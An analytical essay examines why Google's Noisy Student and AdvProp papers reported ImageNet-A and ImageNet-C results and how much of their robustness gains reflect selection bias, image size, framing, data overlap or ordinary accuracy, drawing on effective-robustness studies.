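Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for testing networks that were already trained, and they supplied it in more than one image size, two of which Qizhe Xie and colleagues used. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C both use ImageNet's own classes, so an ImageNet classifier needs no new output layer or additional training examples. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images and ImageNet-A has 7,500, while one of Noisy Student's training cycles for EfficientNet-L2 went through about 6.7 billion, counting repeats.

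ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C were easy to use, so researchers could add them late in a project, but that doesn't explain why they picked these two. ImageNet-V2, the newer counterpart of ImageNet's validation set, was just as easy to use and came out in February 2019, before ImageNet-A. Neither the Noisy Student abstract nor the AdvProp abstract mentions it.

### The tests left room for large gains

ImageNet-V2 left much less room for improvement than ImageNet-A. Orhan noted that models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but they still did fairly well. ImageNet-A also spread the models out far more. In the AdvProp experiments, accuracy rose from EfficientNet-B0 to B7 by about 7 points on ImageNet and by 31 points on ImageNet-A, from 6.7% to 37.7%.

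The creators of the new sets had argued that ImageNet left little room for improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in March 2019 that accuracy on it "nears its ceiling", and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in July that it "has plateaued". The second claim was too strong. SENet, based on the design that won the last ImageNet competition in 2017, reached 82.7% accuracy, and Noisy Student later reached 88.4%, with a third fewer errors. But the leading models were close together. In the Noisy Student paper's comparison, seven networks trained without extra data scored between 82.7% and 85.0%.

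Other Google researchers came to a similar view. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) wrote in the revised version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* that performance on standard benchmarks seemed "to approach a saturation point". When they had people judge BiT-L's mistakes on ImageNet, the judges clearly preferred the official label to the model's answer in only 19% of cases. Saturation gave researchers a reason to look for harder tests, but they did not all choose the same ones. The BiT researchers turned to tasks with few labeled examples and to the VTAB suite, and used ObjectNet to test robustness.

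Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (June 2020) found in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that the original labels might soon stop being useful for comparing models. They had people relabel much of the validation set, often with several correct labels per picture. Most pictures officially labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that chose among the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71%. It had apparently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's labelers tended to choose. The study came seven months after the first Noisy Student paper, so it shows what researchers were starting to think but cannot have caused that paper's choice of test sets.

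The Noisy Student and AdvProp abstracts still report ImageNet accuracy first. The researchers seem to have wanted the new tests alongside ImageNet because a large gain on them makes a modest ImageNet gain look better. AdvProp's gain in percentage points was ten times as large on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. It removed 11% of the errors on ImageNet-A and 4.5% on ImageNet, so by that measure the gain was two and a half times as large.

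### Orhan's results gave Google a score to beat

Orhan argued that ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-A were more useful measures of further progress than ImageNet, because Facebook's models had improved far more on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already suggested this for corruption robustness in July 2018, after they found networks with similar error rates on clean images but quite different mean corruption errors (mCEs).

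Large gains on these test sets are weak evidence that the sets measure something important, because any test on which models do badly leaves room for large gains. Hendrycks and Dietterich's evidence is better, because it shows that models with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet score differently on ImageNet-C. The Google papers don't repeat either argument.

Orhan's scores probably influenced Google more than his argument did. They gave Google a rival company's results on three test sets, including the very new ImageNet-A. The first Noisy Student abstract reports results on the same three sets and uses Facebook's model as the previous best on each. Google's researchers knew his paper, since they took their baseline from it, but it is an inference that they copied his choice of tests.

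### The researchers knew each other

The later version of the Noisy Student paper thanks Hendrycks and Orhan, but they may have become involved only when Google corrected the ImageNet-A baseline, so the acknowledgment is poor evidence about why Google chose the tests.

Cihang Xie, who is already thanked in the first version of Noisy Student, is a better lead. He came to Google as an intern from Johns Hopkins University and was the first author of the AdvProp paper. Quoc Le of Google was an author of both papers, and Mingxing Tan, another AdvProp author, took part in discussions about Noisy Student. The two November abstracts therefore seem to reflect one group's decision, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be. The subject was also not new to Le, who had co-written a paper on testing robustness with videos earlier in 2019.

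Google's earlier ties to ImageNet-C came through Justin Gilmer. Hendrycks and Dietterich thanked him for suggestions in March 2019, and in June he was a co-author of Patch Gaussian. In July the ImageNet-A paper cited his argument that real attackers can often choose any input they want, as part of its case for using unaltered photographs. He then co-wrote the AugMix paper with Hendrycks.

Both November papers also have a university professor as a co-author: Eduard Hovy of Carnegie Mellon on Noisy Student and Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins on AdvProp. Neither paper indicates who suggested the robustness tests.

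Personal contact would have helped Google's researchers hear about the tests early, but they could have adopted them quickly without it. Orhan used public models, code and images, and had results the same month ImageNet-A appeared.

### Did papers with poor scores leave them out?

The impression of quick adoption comes from papers that reported large gains. Other teams may have run the tests, seen nothing impressive and left the results out. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a standard set would prevent "result cherry picking". It stops researchers from choosing only the corruptions that suit their method, but they can still choose not to publish their overall score.

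A missing score is hard to interpret by itself. Qizhe Xie and colleagues wrote that an earlier self-training paper by Yalniz and colleagues at Facebook "did not show significant improvements" on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. The Facebook paper dates from May 2019, two months before ImageNet-A existed, so this wording does not mean that its method failed on that set. The AugMix paper gives no ImageNet-A score either, although Hendrycks had led the work on that set, possibly because AugMix used ResNet-50. That network's mistakes defined ImageNet-A, so almost any score would have been close to zero. BiT's missing scores do not indicate failure, since Google later found large gains from its approach on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

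Some of the reported scores were unimpressive. The AdvProp paper reports a 0.1-point gain for EfficientNet-B3 on ImageNet-A. Qizhe Xie and colleagues disclosed that their robustness scores come from a version of EfficientNet-L2 without the final fine-tuning at higher resolution, because that step worsened the results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Their best ImageNet score and their best robustness scores therefore come from slightly different models.

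Researchers could check for selective reporting by running the released models from image classification papers published after 2019 on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. They could then compare models whose papers reported these scores with models whose papers didn't. The models compared would need similar ImageNet accuracy, because weaker models do worse on nearly everything. If the models with unreported scores did clearly worse, selective reporting would be the likely reason. For models that companies never released, only the companies' own experiment records could show whether scores were left out selectively.

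### Safety and accuracy as motives

The creators of the test sets wrote about safety. Hendrycks and Dietterich called the study of robustness "a pressing necessity" as models enter safety-critical settings. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported their work. The ImageNet-A paper refers to computer vision in "increasingly precarious environments".

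The two November papers from Google treat robustness mainly as a sign of good recognition. Qizhe Xie and colleagues wrote that people consider the test sets robustness benchmarks because the images are harder than ImageNet's or different from the training images. They called their gains surprising because they had not deliberately optimized for robustness. Neither the introduction to their first version nor the conclusion of the later one mentions safety. Cihang Xie and colleagues noted that adversarial examples threaten security, but used them to improve accuracy rather than to defend against attacks.

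The AugMix paper, which has Hendrycks as one of its two lead authors, is closer to the original motive. It ends with the hope of more reliable models, which it calls "a necessity for models deployed in safety-critical environments".

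## What besides better recognition can raise an ImageNet-A score?

A classifier can score higher on ImageNet-A without being better at recognition if it makes different mistakes from the ResNet-50s used to filter the test images, receives larger images or ones in which the object fills more of the frame, or was trained on some of the test photographs. In tests from 2022, seven models scored 8 to 17 points higher when fine-tuned for larger images. Image size probably explains part of Noisy Student's lead over Facebook's ResNeXt WSL, but it can hardly explain the gain over the same network without Noisy Student training.

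### Selection bias

Suppose classifiers A and B each get 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and 120 of those photographs are the same for both. On a hard test set made from the 200 photographs A got wrong, A scores 0% and B, which got 80 of them right, scores 40%. Using B's errors instead would reverse the scores. The two classifiers are equally accurate on the original 1,000 photographs, so the 40-point gap comes entirely from which classifier was used to select the test set.

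B's score on such a set is the share of A's errors that B avoids:

$$P(B \text{ right} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = \frac{200-120}{200} = 40\%.$$

A model that fails on different photographs from model A therefore gets a high score, even if it fails just as often. A newly trained copy of model A would also score a little above zero, because no two training runs produce exactly the same errors.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found something close to this in two real models, ResNet-50 and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text from the web. The paper also introduced a test set, ImageNet-Hard, made up of 10,980 pictures that CLIP had got wrong in existing sets.

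| Test set | Filter | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 75.75% | 75.03% |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 71.28% |
| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP | 14.74% | 1.86% |

AlexNet, a 2012 model weaker than CLIP, scores 7.34% on ImageNet-Hard, about four times CLIP's score. CLIP does recognize unusual pictures better than ResNet-50. It leads by 30 points on ObjectNet and by 35 on a set of black-and-white sketches, and neither set was built by searching for ResNet-50's errors. On ImageNet-A, its lead is 71 points. The sets differ in other ways too, but selection probably explains a good part of why its lead is larger there.

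Facebook's ResNeXt WSL is based on ResNet, the architecture used to filter ImageNet-A, and EfficientNet is not, so the filter could have put Facebook's model at a disadvantage in Google's comparisons. The disadvantage can't have been large, because the plain EfficientNet-L2 scored 11.4 points lower than ResNeXt WSL on ImageNet-A with almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

Training data could matter more than design. The filter networks and the plain EfficientNet-L2 were trained on ImageNet alone. The Noisy Student version was also trained on 81 million other photographs, so its mistakes were more likely to differ from the filters' mistakes. This may have enlarged its 34.1-point gain, but the published scores aren't enough to work out by how much. Building a second hard set with a Noisy Student model as the filter would help test this. If the plain network did better on that set than the Noisy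 Student model's close relatives, the way the images were selected would account for a substantial part of the gain.

### Preparing the images differently

Before a photograph is fed to a network, software resizes it and usually crops it to the center. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared Big Transfer (BiT) models with newer networks, including vision transformers, whose design comes from language models. For their main results, they rescaled every image to 256 by 256 pixels, kept the central 224 by 224, and normalized the colors with the training set's mean and standard deviation.

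They then repeated the tests without changing the models' weights, using the settings that timm, a widely used software library, recommends for each model. All these models had trained on ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet, standard preparation | ImageNet, timm's preparation | ImageNet-A, standard preparation | ImageNet-A, timm's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50x1 | 74.03% | 80.05% | 10.97% | 26.89% |
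| BiT ResNet-50x3 | 77.92% | 83.59% | 24.08% | 46.72% |
| BiT ResNet-101x1 | 75.85% | 82.04% | 16.29% | 38.32% |
| BiT ResNet-101x3 | 78.20% | 84.19% | 27.11% | 53.12% |
| BiT ResNet-152x2 | 78.00% | 84.17% | 27.15% | 52.97% |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 78.16% | 84.49% | 30.84% | 58.52% |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 84.38% | 84.33% | 47.08% | 46.36% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 85.83% | 85.95% | 59.52% | 58.96% |

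(The paper's text says that the smallest BiT model jumped from 10.97% to 38.98%. That second figure is its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and the correct one is 26.89%.)

The largest BiT model gained almost 28 points, without further training, when the standard image preparation was replaced with timm's. It went from 16 points behind ViT-L/16 to 12 points ahead, so the choice of preparation changed which of the two designs appeared to cope better with difficult photographs.

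Pinto and colleagues do not list timm's settings for BiT, but the main change was probably image size, since BiT's own fine-tuning rule uses 480-pixel crops. If so, the low scores were misleading, because the standard preparation gave BiT smaller images than it was fine-tuned on. With timm's settings, its ImageNet accuracy also rose by about six points. Still, Pinto and colleagues had a reason to use the same preparation for every model. Choosing the best preparation for each model by its test score would fit the models to the test, a problem Djolonga and colleagues also acknowledged in their work on resolution.

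The same paper has better evidence on image size. It includes seven models, a mix of transformers and modern convolutional networks, each in one version for 224-pixel images and another fine-tuned for 384-pixel images. The larger size came with a gain of 8.3 to 16.7 points on ImageNet-A and no more than 1.6 on ImageNet. For ConvNeXt-XL, the most accurate of the seven, errors fell by 22% on ImageNet-A and 6% on ImageNet. Larger images can therefore produce a gain on ImageNet-A that looks outsized next to the ImageNet gain, without a special training method.

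### Background and object size

Size may matter so much on ImageNet-A because of the photographs' backgrounds. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that the backgrounds made the set difficult, and found them larger, more cluttered and stranger than ImageNet's. They took 100 random ImageNet-A photographs and used a standard technique to highlight the regions that most influenced a ResNeXt-50. The network labeled only 6% of the photographs correctly, and in about 70% of its failures the highlighted region did not touch the object. In one photograph of a lynx on a wooden bridge, the highlighted region was on the bridge, and the network labeled the image "park bench".

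Ten volunteers then drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers tested ordinary classifiers on the contents of the boxes.

| Model | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

ResNet-50's gain exaggerates the effect. The set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to them, even a pointless one, would make ResNet-50 classify some of them correctly. The EfficientNets were not used to select the photographs, and they still gained 11 and 15 points.

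Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the software scales the crop to fill the network's input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave ResNet-50 smaller inputs, so that each object stayed roughly as large as in the whole photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy on these inputs was 16.94%. By this measure, about two thirds of its gain from cropping came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object. The split is rough because the network had never trained on such small inputs.

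In 41% of the photographs, the object's longer side is at most a quarter of the picture's, so it spans at most 56 pixels of a 224-pixel input. Doubling the input size helped most with small objects, raising accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53% on the 868 photographs in which the object's longer side spanned only 14 to 28 pixels.

The team also tried an object detector, which finds and labels objects without volunteers marking them by hand. They trained it on ImageNet pictures that came with boxes around the objects and took its most confident label as the answer. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31%, compared with 7.43% for the plain classifier with equally large images. Adding the detector's proposed boxes to EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp raised its score from 44.70% to 53.95%. These gains are real, since the systems were not given the object's location, but they come from finding objects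 better rather than from better distinguishing similar ones, such as a lynx and a cat.

Clutter and object size leave much of ImageNet-A's difficulty unexplained. Li and colleagues made a cleaner set of 3,286 pictures, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the object takes up about as much of the frame as it usually does in ImageNet. They kept only pictures whose object ResNet-50 still misclassified after cropping. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on the set. Two people who had practiced with the 200 classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600 pictures. The objects themselves are evidently also hard to recognize, because of odd poses, poor light or something blocking the view.

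### Zooming in

Taesiri and colleagues showed that a cruder method also works. They enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the center, without boxes or a detector. Compared with the usual preparation, this raised ResNet-50's score from 0.09% to 14.58% and that of ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer, from 9.64% to 24.69%. The ViT-B/32 result is better evidence because that model was not used to select ImageNet-A's images.

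Zooming in on the center helps because the objects tend to be there. For each of nine positions in the picture, Taesiri and colleagues counted how many photographs a model could classify correctly at one or more of several zoom levels. The worst position scored about 25 points below the center on ImageNet-A, about 23 on ObjectNet, and between 1 and 5 on the other sets. A model could therefore raise its ImageNet-A score by learning to attend to the center. CLIP gained nothing from the zoom, apparently because it uses some of the background to recognize an object.

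Their most striking number needs care. They made 324 versions of each photograph, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted a model as correct if it was right on any one of them. ResNet-50 then "solved" 66.68% of ImageNet-A. But there are only 200 classes, so a guesser who named a different class each time would be certain to hit the right one, and a guesser who picked at random every time would still succeed on about

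$$1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

of the photographs. ResNet-50 does worse than both because it tends to repeat its mistakes. The 66.68% doesn't show that the network could recognize two thirds of the objects if only someone framed them well.

Software that isn't given the correct answer gains much less. Taesiri and colleagues modified MEMO, a method that briefly retrains a network on each test picture until its predictions for 16 altered copies become more confident and consistent. When the copies were random zooms, the scores of three versions of ResNet-50 rose from 0.00% to 1.31%, from 3.87% to 5.76%, and from 7.97% to 13.61%.

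### How much of Noisy Student's gain was image size?

Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-L2 on 475-pixel images and used 800-pixel images for its best ImageNet result. They don't state the size for ImageNet-A, but it was presumably one of these. Orhan probably tested ResNeXt WSL at the usual 224 pixels. EfficientNet-L2's 22.7-point lead (83.7% against 61.0%) therefore comes partly from comparing large images with small ones.

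Pinto and colleagues tested seven models at two image sizes. If ResNeXt WSL had gained as much from larger images as these models did, it would have scored between 69% and 78%, and Noisy Student would have led by 6 to 14 points. This estimate is rough, because the seven models were different networks and were tested only up to 384 pixels. But image size could easily account for a third of the lead, and perhaps for most of it.

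Differences in image size or framing probably do not explain Noisy Student's 34.1-point gain over the plain EfficientNet-L2. Xie and colleagues tested both networks at matching image sizes on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, and very likely did the same on ImageNet-A, which would give both networks the same number of pixels and the same framing. Noisy Student may have become better at picking small objects out of clutter, but that would count as better recognition, since it got no help from a crop.

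### Were the test photographs in the training data?

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warned that training images from the internet may come from the same sources. That could apply to both JFT-300M and Facebook's Instagram collection. Xie and colleagues say they removed ImageNet's validation images from JFT, but they don't mention doing the same for ImageNet-A.

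Copies of ImageNet-A photographs in JFT would have helped Noisy Student less than one might expect, because the student learned the teacher's labels instead of JFT's. The first teacher was an EfficientNet-B7, and a network of that kind gets about 62% of ImageNet-A wrong, so the student would mostly have memorized wrong answers. Other pictures of the same animal could have helped more, if the teacher recognized it in a clearer shot and the student applied that label to the difficult one.

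Big Transfer reports near-duplicates in JFT for 6,470 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 13%. At the same rate, about 970 ImageNet-A photographs would have near-duplicates in JFT. If the plain network got all of these wrong and the student got all of them right, that would add 13 points, well under half of the gain. The true rate for ImageNet-A could be higher or lower, because its photographs came from different sources than the validation images.

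The risk from overlap is greater for models that learned from labels people wrote themselves. An Instagram user who posted a photograph of a dragonfly may well have added the right hashtag, and a model that memorized the photograph with its hashtag would have the right answer. Overlap could therefore have raised the score of ResNeXt WSL, which Google used as a baseline, more than Noisy Student's.

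Google could find out whether overlap with JFT raised the scores by searching JFT for near-copies of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs and rescoring the models without the photographs that have matches. Outsiders could run a similar check on the public YFCC100M collection, but someone would first have to test on ImageNet-A the Noisy Student models trained with that collection.

### What ImageNet-A can still distinguish

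Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The revised Noisy Student paper reported 83.7%, already within about six points of that. A model can in principle do better than the students, but wrong or ambiguous labels also limit its score. One picture labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it, and Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs because they showed objects from more than one class or because volunteers could not find the object even when they knew the label.

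The 127 doubtful photographs make small differences between high scores hard to interpret. The gap between 88% and 90% is 150 photographs, only slightly more than the number in doubt. Such a gap would be little reason to rank one strong model above another, even before considering differences in image size or training data.

ImageNet-A is more useful at lower scores, for comparing two versions of one network with the same image preparation. Pinto and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21k. With the earlier training, accuracy rose from 83.73% to 85.53% on ImageNet and from 35.79% to 52.63% on ImageNet-A. Errors fell by 11% on ImageNet and 26% on ImageNet-A. Both versions had the same design and image size, so the extra photographs probably caused the gains, although selection bias may again have favored the version trained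 on more than ImageNet.

ImageNet-Hard leaves more room for improvement. A Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 using 800-pixel images scored highest in the main comparison, at 39.0%, while the classifiers using 224-pixel images scored below 19%. But Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong. The set also favors models that are unlike CLIP, because it consists of images that CLIP misclassified.

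## Were the models more robust than their ordinary accuracy predicts?

Noisy Student and Facebook's ResNeXt WSL were somewhat more robust than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. The public BiT models showed no such advantage, at least on ImageNet-V2, the newer counterpart of ImageNet's validation set. The prediction is most reliable on that test set, and Noisy Student scored 1.1 points higher there than a typical model with the same ImageNet accuracy would. On ImageNet-A the difference was probably closer to 10 points, but most of Noisy Student's gain there is what we would expect from any classifier with its ImageNet accuracy.

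More accurate models tend to do better on every test set. If a new training method raises accuracy on both clean and foggy photographs, it may have made the model more robust to fog, or it may have made it a better classifier in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to distinguish these explanations in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

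### Effective and relative robustness

Each model $f$ has an accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ on a set with a distribution shift. Taori and colleagues took models trained only on ImageNet, with no special method for robustness, and fitted a baseline $\beta$ that predicts the second accuracy from the first. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual and predicted accuracy:

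$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A typical model has an effective robustness of about zero. The baseline is a straight line, but only after both accuracies go through the logit function, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With slope $A$ and intercept $B$,

$$\beta(a) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big[A \cdot \mathrm{logit}(a) + B\big].$$

For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) give $A = 0.9225$ and $B = -0.4896$ in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. Taori and colleagues measured Noisy Student's ImageNet accuracy as 88.32%, which has a logit of 2.023. The line then predicts a logit of $0.9225 \times 2.023 - 0.4896 = 1.377$ on ImageNet-V2, or an accuracy of 79.8%. A typical model with Noisy Student's ImageNet accuracy would therefore lose about 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues' own line,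 fitted to a slightly different collection of models, gives a loss of 8.6 points. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points, so its effective robustness by their line is 1.1 points, about an eighth of the expected loss.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice, because a method might lower both accuracies and leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ with the same model $f$ before the method was applied:

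$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Models trained against adversarial attacks show why both measures are needed. On one set of video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5. They did better on these frames than their low ordinary accuracy predicted, but still got more of them wrong than ordinary models did.

### The test of 204 models

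Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They describe 78 standard models, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. (These add up to 194, and the paper doesn't explain the other ten.)

Seven of the tests used unaltered images. These were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, two collections of single video frames, and a harder version of each collection. In the harder versions, a model had to correctly classify both a frame and up to 20 similar frames around it. The remaining tests used artificial corruptions, altered textures and adversarial attacks.

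On ImageNet-V2, the line fits the standard models almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. The fit is nearly as good on ObjectNet and one set of video frames (0.95), and less good on the other set (0.83). Most network designs and most methods intended to improve robustness fall along the same line. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on much more data. Here are the models most relevant to Noisy Student and BiT.

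| Model | Extra training images | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | JFT, labeled by a teacher | 88.32% | +1.11 |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 48 | Instagram | 85.44% | +1.26 |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 8 | Instagram | 82.69% | +1.59 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-152x4 | ImageNet-21k | 85.18% | −0.31 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet-21k | 84.78% | −1.35 |
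| ResNet-101 trained on JFT | JFT with its own labels | 79.20% | −0.23 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | none | 85.09% | +0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment | none | 84.73% | +0.11 |
| ResNeXt-101, width 8 | none | 79.31% | −0.34 |

ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs, so sampling error alone is about 0.4 points for each model. That error is too large to rank Noisy Student against ResNeXt WSL, though both are probably above the line. All five BiT-M models in the study are below it, most of them only slightly.

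The study includes neither BiT-L, the version of BiT trained on JFT, nor the plain EfficientNet-L2, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 1.11 points came from Noisy Student training. The closest substitute for the plain L2 is the EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment, at 0.11 points, which suggests that most of the gain came from that training.

The comparison is cleaner for Facebook's models because the two width-8 networks have the same design. According to the published figures, training on the Instagram photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by about 6.2 points. The line predicts about 4.3 of those points from the rise in ImageNet accuracy, and the other 1.9 are a gain in effective robustness.

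Extra data did not reliably help. The ResNet-101 trained on 300 million JFT images had no effective robustness, even though Noisy Student drew on the same collection. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness. More images of the same kind seem to improve robustness only as much as ordinary accuracy predicts. Only images of a different kind seem to improve it further, and they don't always do so.

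### ImageNet-A and the "outsized impact"

ImageNet-A's makers chose its photographs by testing ResNet-50s. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while the scores of more accurate models rise steeply. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. In the upper range, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They concluded that filtering images this way does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift, since later models quickly caught up.

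Above the bend, nearly every improvement in ordinary accuracy comes with a disproportionately large improvement on ImageNet-A, so the "outsized impact on robustness" that Xie and colleagues claimed for Noisy Student's accuracy gain is not unusual on that benchmark.

Taori and colleagues' table of effective robustness covers only ImageNet-V2, but other published scores allow a rough estimate for ImageNet-A. The predictions in the next table come from a line drawn on the logit scale through the scores of two EfficientNets trained only on labeled images, B0 (76.9% on ImageNet and 6.7% on ImageNet-A) and B7 (84.3% and 37.7%).

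| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Predicted ImageNet-A accuracy | Actual ImageNet-A accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, width 8, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 12% | 10.2% | −2 |
| EfficientNet-L2, labeled images only | 85.5% | 48% | 49.6% | +2 |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 48 | 85.4% | 47% | 61.0% | +14 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 88.4% | 74% | 83.7% | +10 |

The first two models fall within two points of the line although they were not used to draw it, which is reassuring because the line is based on only two networks. The line predicts that an ordinary classifier as accurate as Noisy Student would have gained about 26 of the 34 points that Noisy Student added to the plain EfficientNet-L2, leaving a surplus of about 8. However, no model trained on ImageNet alone had reached Noisy Student's 88.4% accuracy, so this prediction extends the line beyond the data.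 The filter may also account for part of the surplus, because it favors models trained on something other than ImageNet.

The ImageNet-C results are similar. Noisy Student raised EfficientNet-L2's plain accuracy on the 224-pixel corrupted images from 62.6% to 76.5%, a gain of 13.9 points. A line through ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-L2 without Noisy Student predicts about 9 of those points. This estimate is weaker because there is no third network to check the line against.

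"Outsized" is therefore an accurate description of the raw scores, but as a claim about the method it applies only to the smaller part of the gain that ordinary accuracy does not predict. Noisy Student's effective robustness was also no higher than ResNeXt WSL's on either ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-A, and it beat that model mainly because its ordinary accuracy was higher.

The exception was video, where Noisy Student had an effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two tests that required a model to be right on a whole group of similar frames. It was the only model trained on extra data that combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on these tests. This fits its steadiness on ImageNet-P and suggests that training a student to give the same answer for distorted copies of a picture also helps it handle real changes between frames.

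### Do artificial corruptions predict natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues also tested whether models that handle artificial corruptions unusually well for their accuracy also handle natural shifts unusually well. They computed effective robustness to each type of shift and measured the correlation between the two, leaving out the standard models.

| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
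|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-A | about 0 |
| Video frames, first set | 0.61 |
| Video frames, second set | 0.52 |

Robustness to corruptions is a poor predictor of robustness on the first three tests and a somewhat better one for the video frames, perhaps because these are often blurred or compressed. One of the study's own models, a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression, had an effective robustness of 13.3 points on ImageNet-C but 0.05 on ImageNet-V2.

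Robustness to some individual corruptions was a better predictor. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNet-V2, but a model trained on brightness changes was no more robust on ImageNet-V2, so the link is probably not causal.

These results are compatible with the rank correlation of 0.97 that Djolonga and colleagues found between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, because that correlation used raw scores, which rise with ordinary accuracy on both sets. Once Taori and colleagues had removed the part that accuracy explains, scores on the two sets were almost uncorrelated. A good ImageNet-C score is thus weak evidence that a model will handle unusual photographs better than its ImageNet accuracy suggests, though it is still decent evidence that the model is accurate.

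### Does it matter where a gain comes from?

Someone choosing a classifier for a phone app has no reason to care whether its ordinary accuracy predicted its score on harder images. Taori and colleagues illustrate effective robustness with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14, but the second makes fewer mistakes on both tests, so nearly everyone should prefer it. They agree that more accurate models are "clearly useful". Noisy Student's gain on ImageNet-A likewise comes from correctly classifying photographs that the plain network got wrong, whether or not its ordinary accuracy predicted that gain.

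I would not conclude from this that effective robustness is a technicality.

Comparing a model's robustness with what its accuracy predicts helps researchers decide what to try next. If accuracy explains a gain in robustness, any other method that raised accuracy as much would have produced it, and the ordinary ImageNet score would have been enough to pick the better model. A larger gain than accuracy predicts suggests that something in the data or training is worth copying. Raising accuracy alone improves robustness slowly. Even at 88% on ImageNet, a typical model still loses more than 8 points on new photographs collected in nearly the same way.

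### What happens to BiT during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues, also at Google, filled the gap left by BiT-L's absence. They fine-tuned BiT models pre-trained on JFT on ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every pass over the training images. They usually trained only the BiT models' final layer, which turns the network's features into class predictions, but in smaller networks, training all the layers instead made little difference.

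On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, then fell to zero by the end. Larger BiT networks had higher peaks. Networks that started from random weights never had effective robustness. On ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, the largest BiT-L kept some of its effective robustness to the end. The researchers don't know why those two sets differ from ImageNet-V2.

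As training continued, accuracy rose on both the standard and the shifted test, but effective robustness fell. A user would still want the finished model because it was more accurate on both tests. The half-trained model merely exceeded the shifted-test accuracy that its modest ImageNet accuracy predicted.

BiT-L made different mistakes from other models. It correctly classified about a tenth of the ImageNet validation images that every model in the standard collection got wrong. Those images make up 4.8% of the validation set, and BiT-L got 237 of them right, across 198 classes. The researchers looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. Some of the images that the other models all got wrong probably have wrong labels, so a few of BiT-L's successes may not be real.

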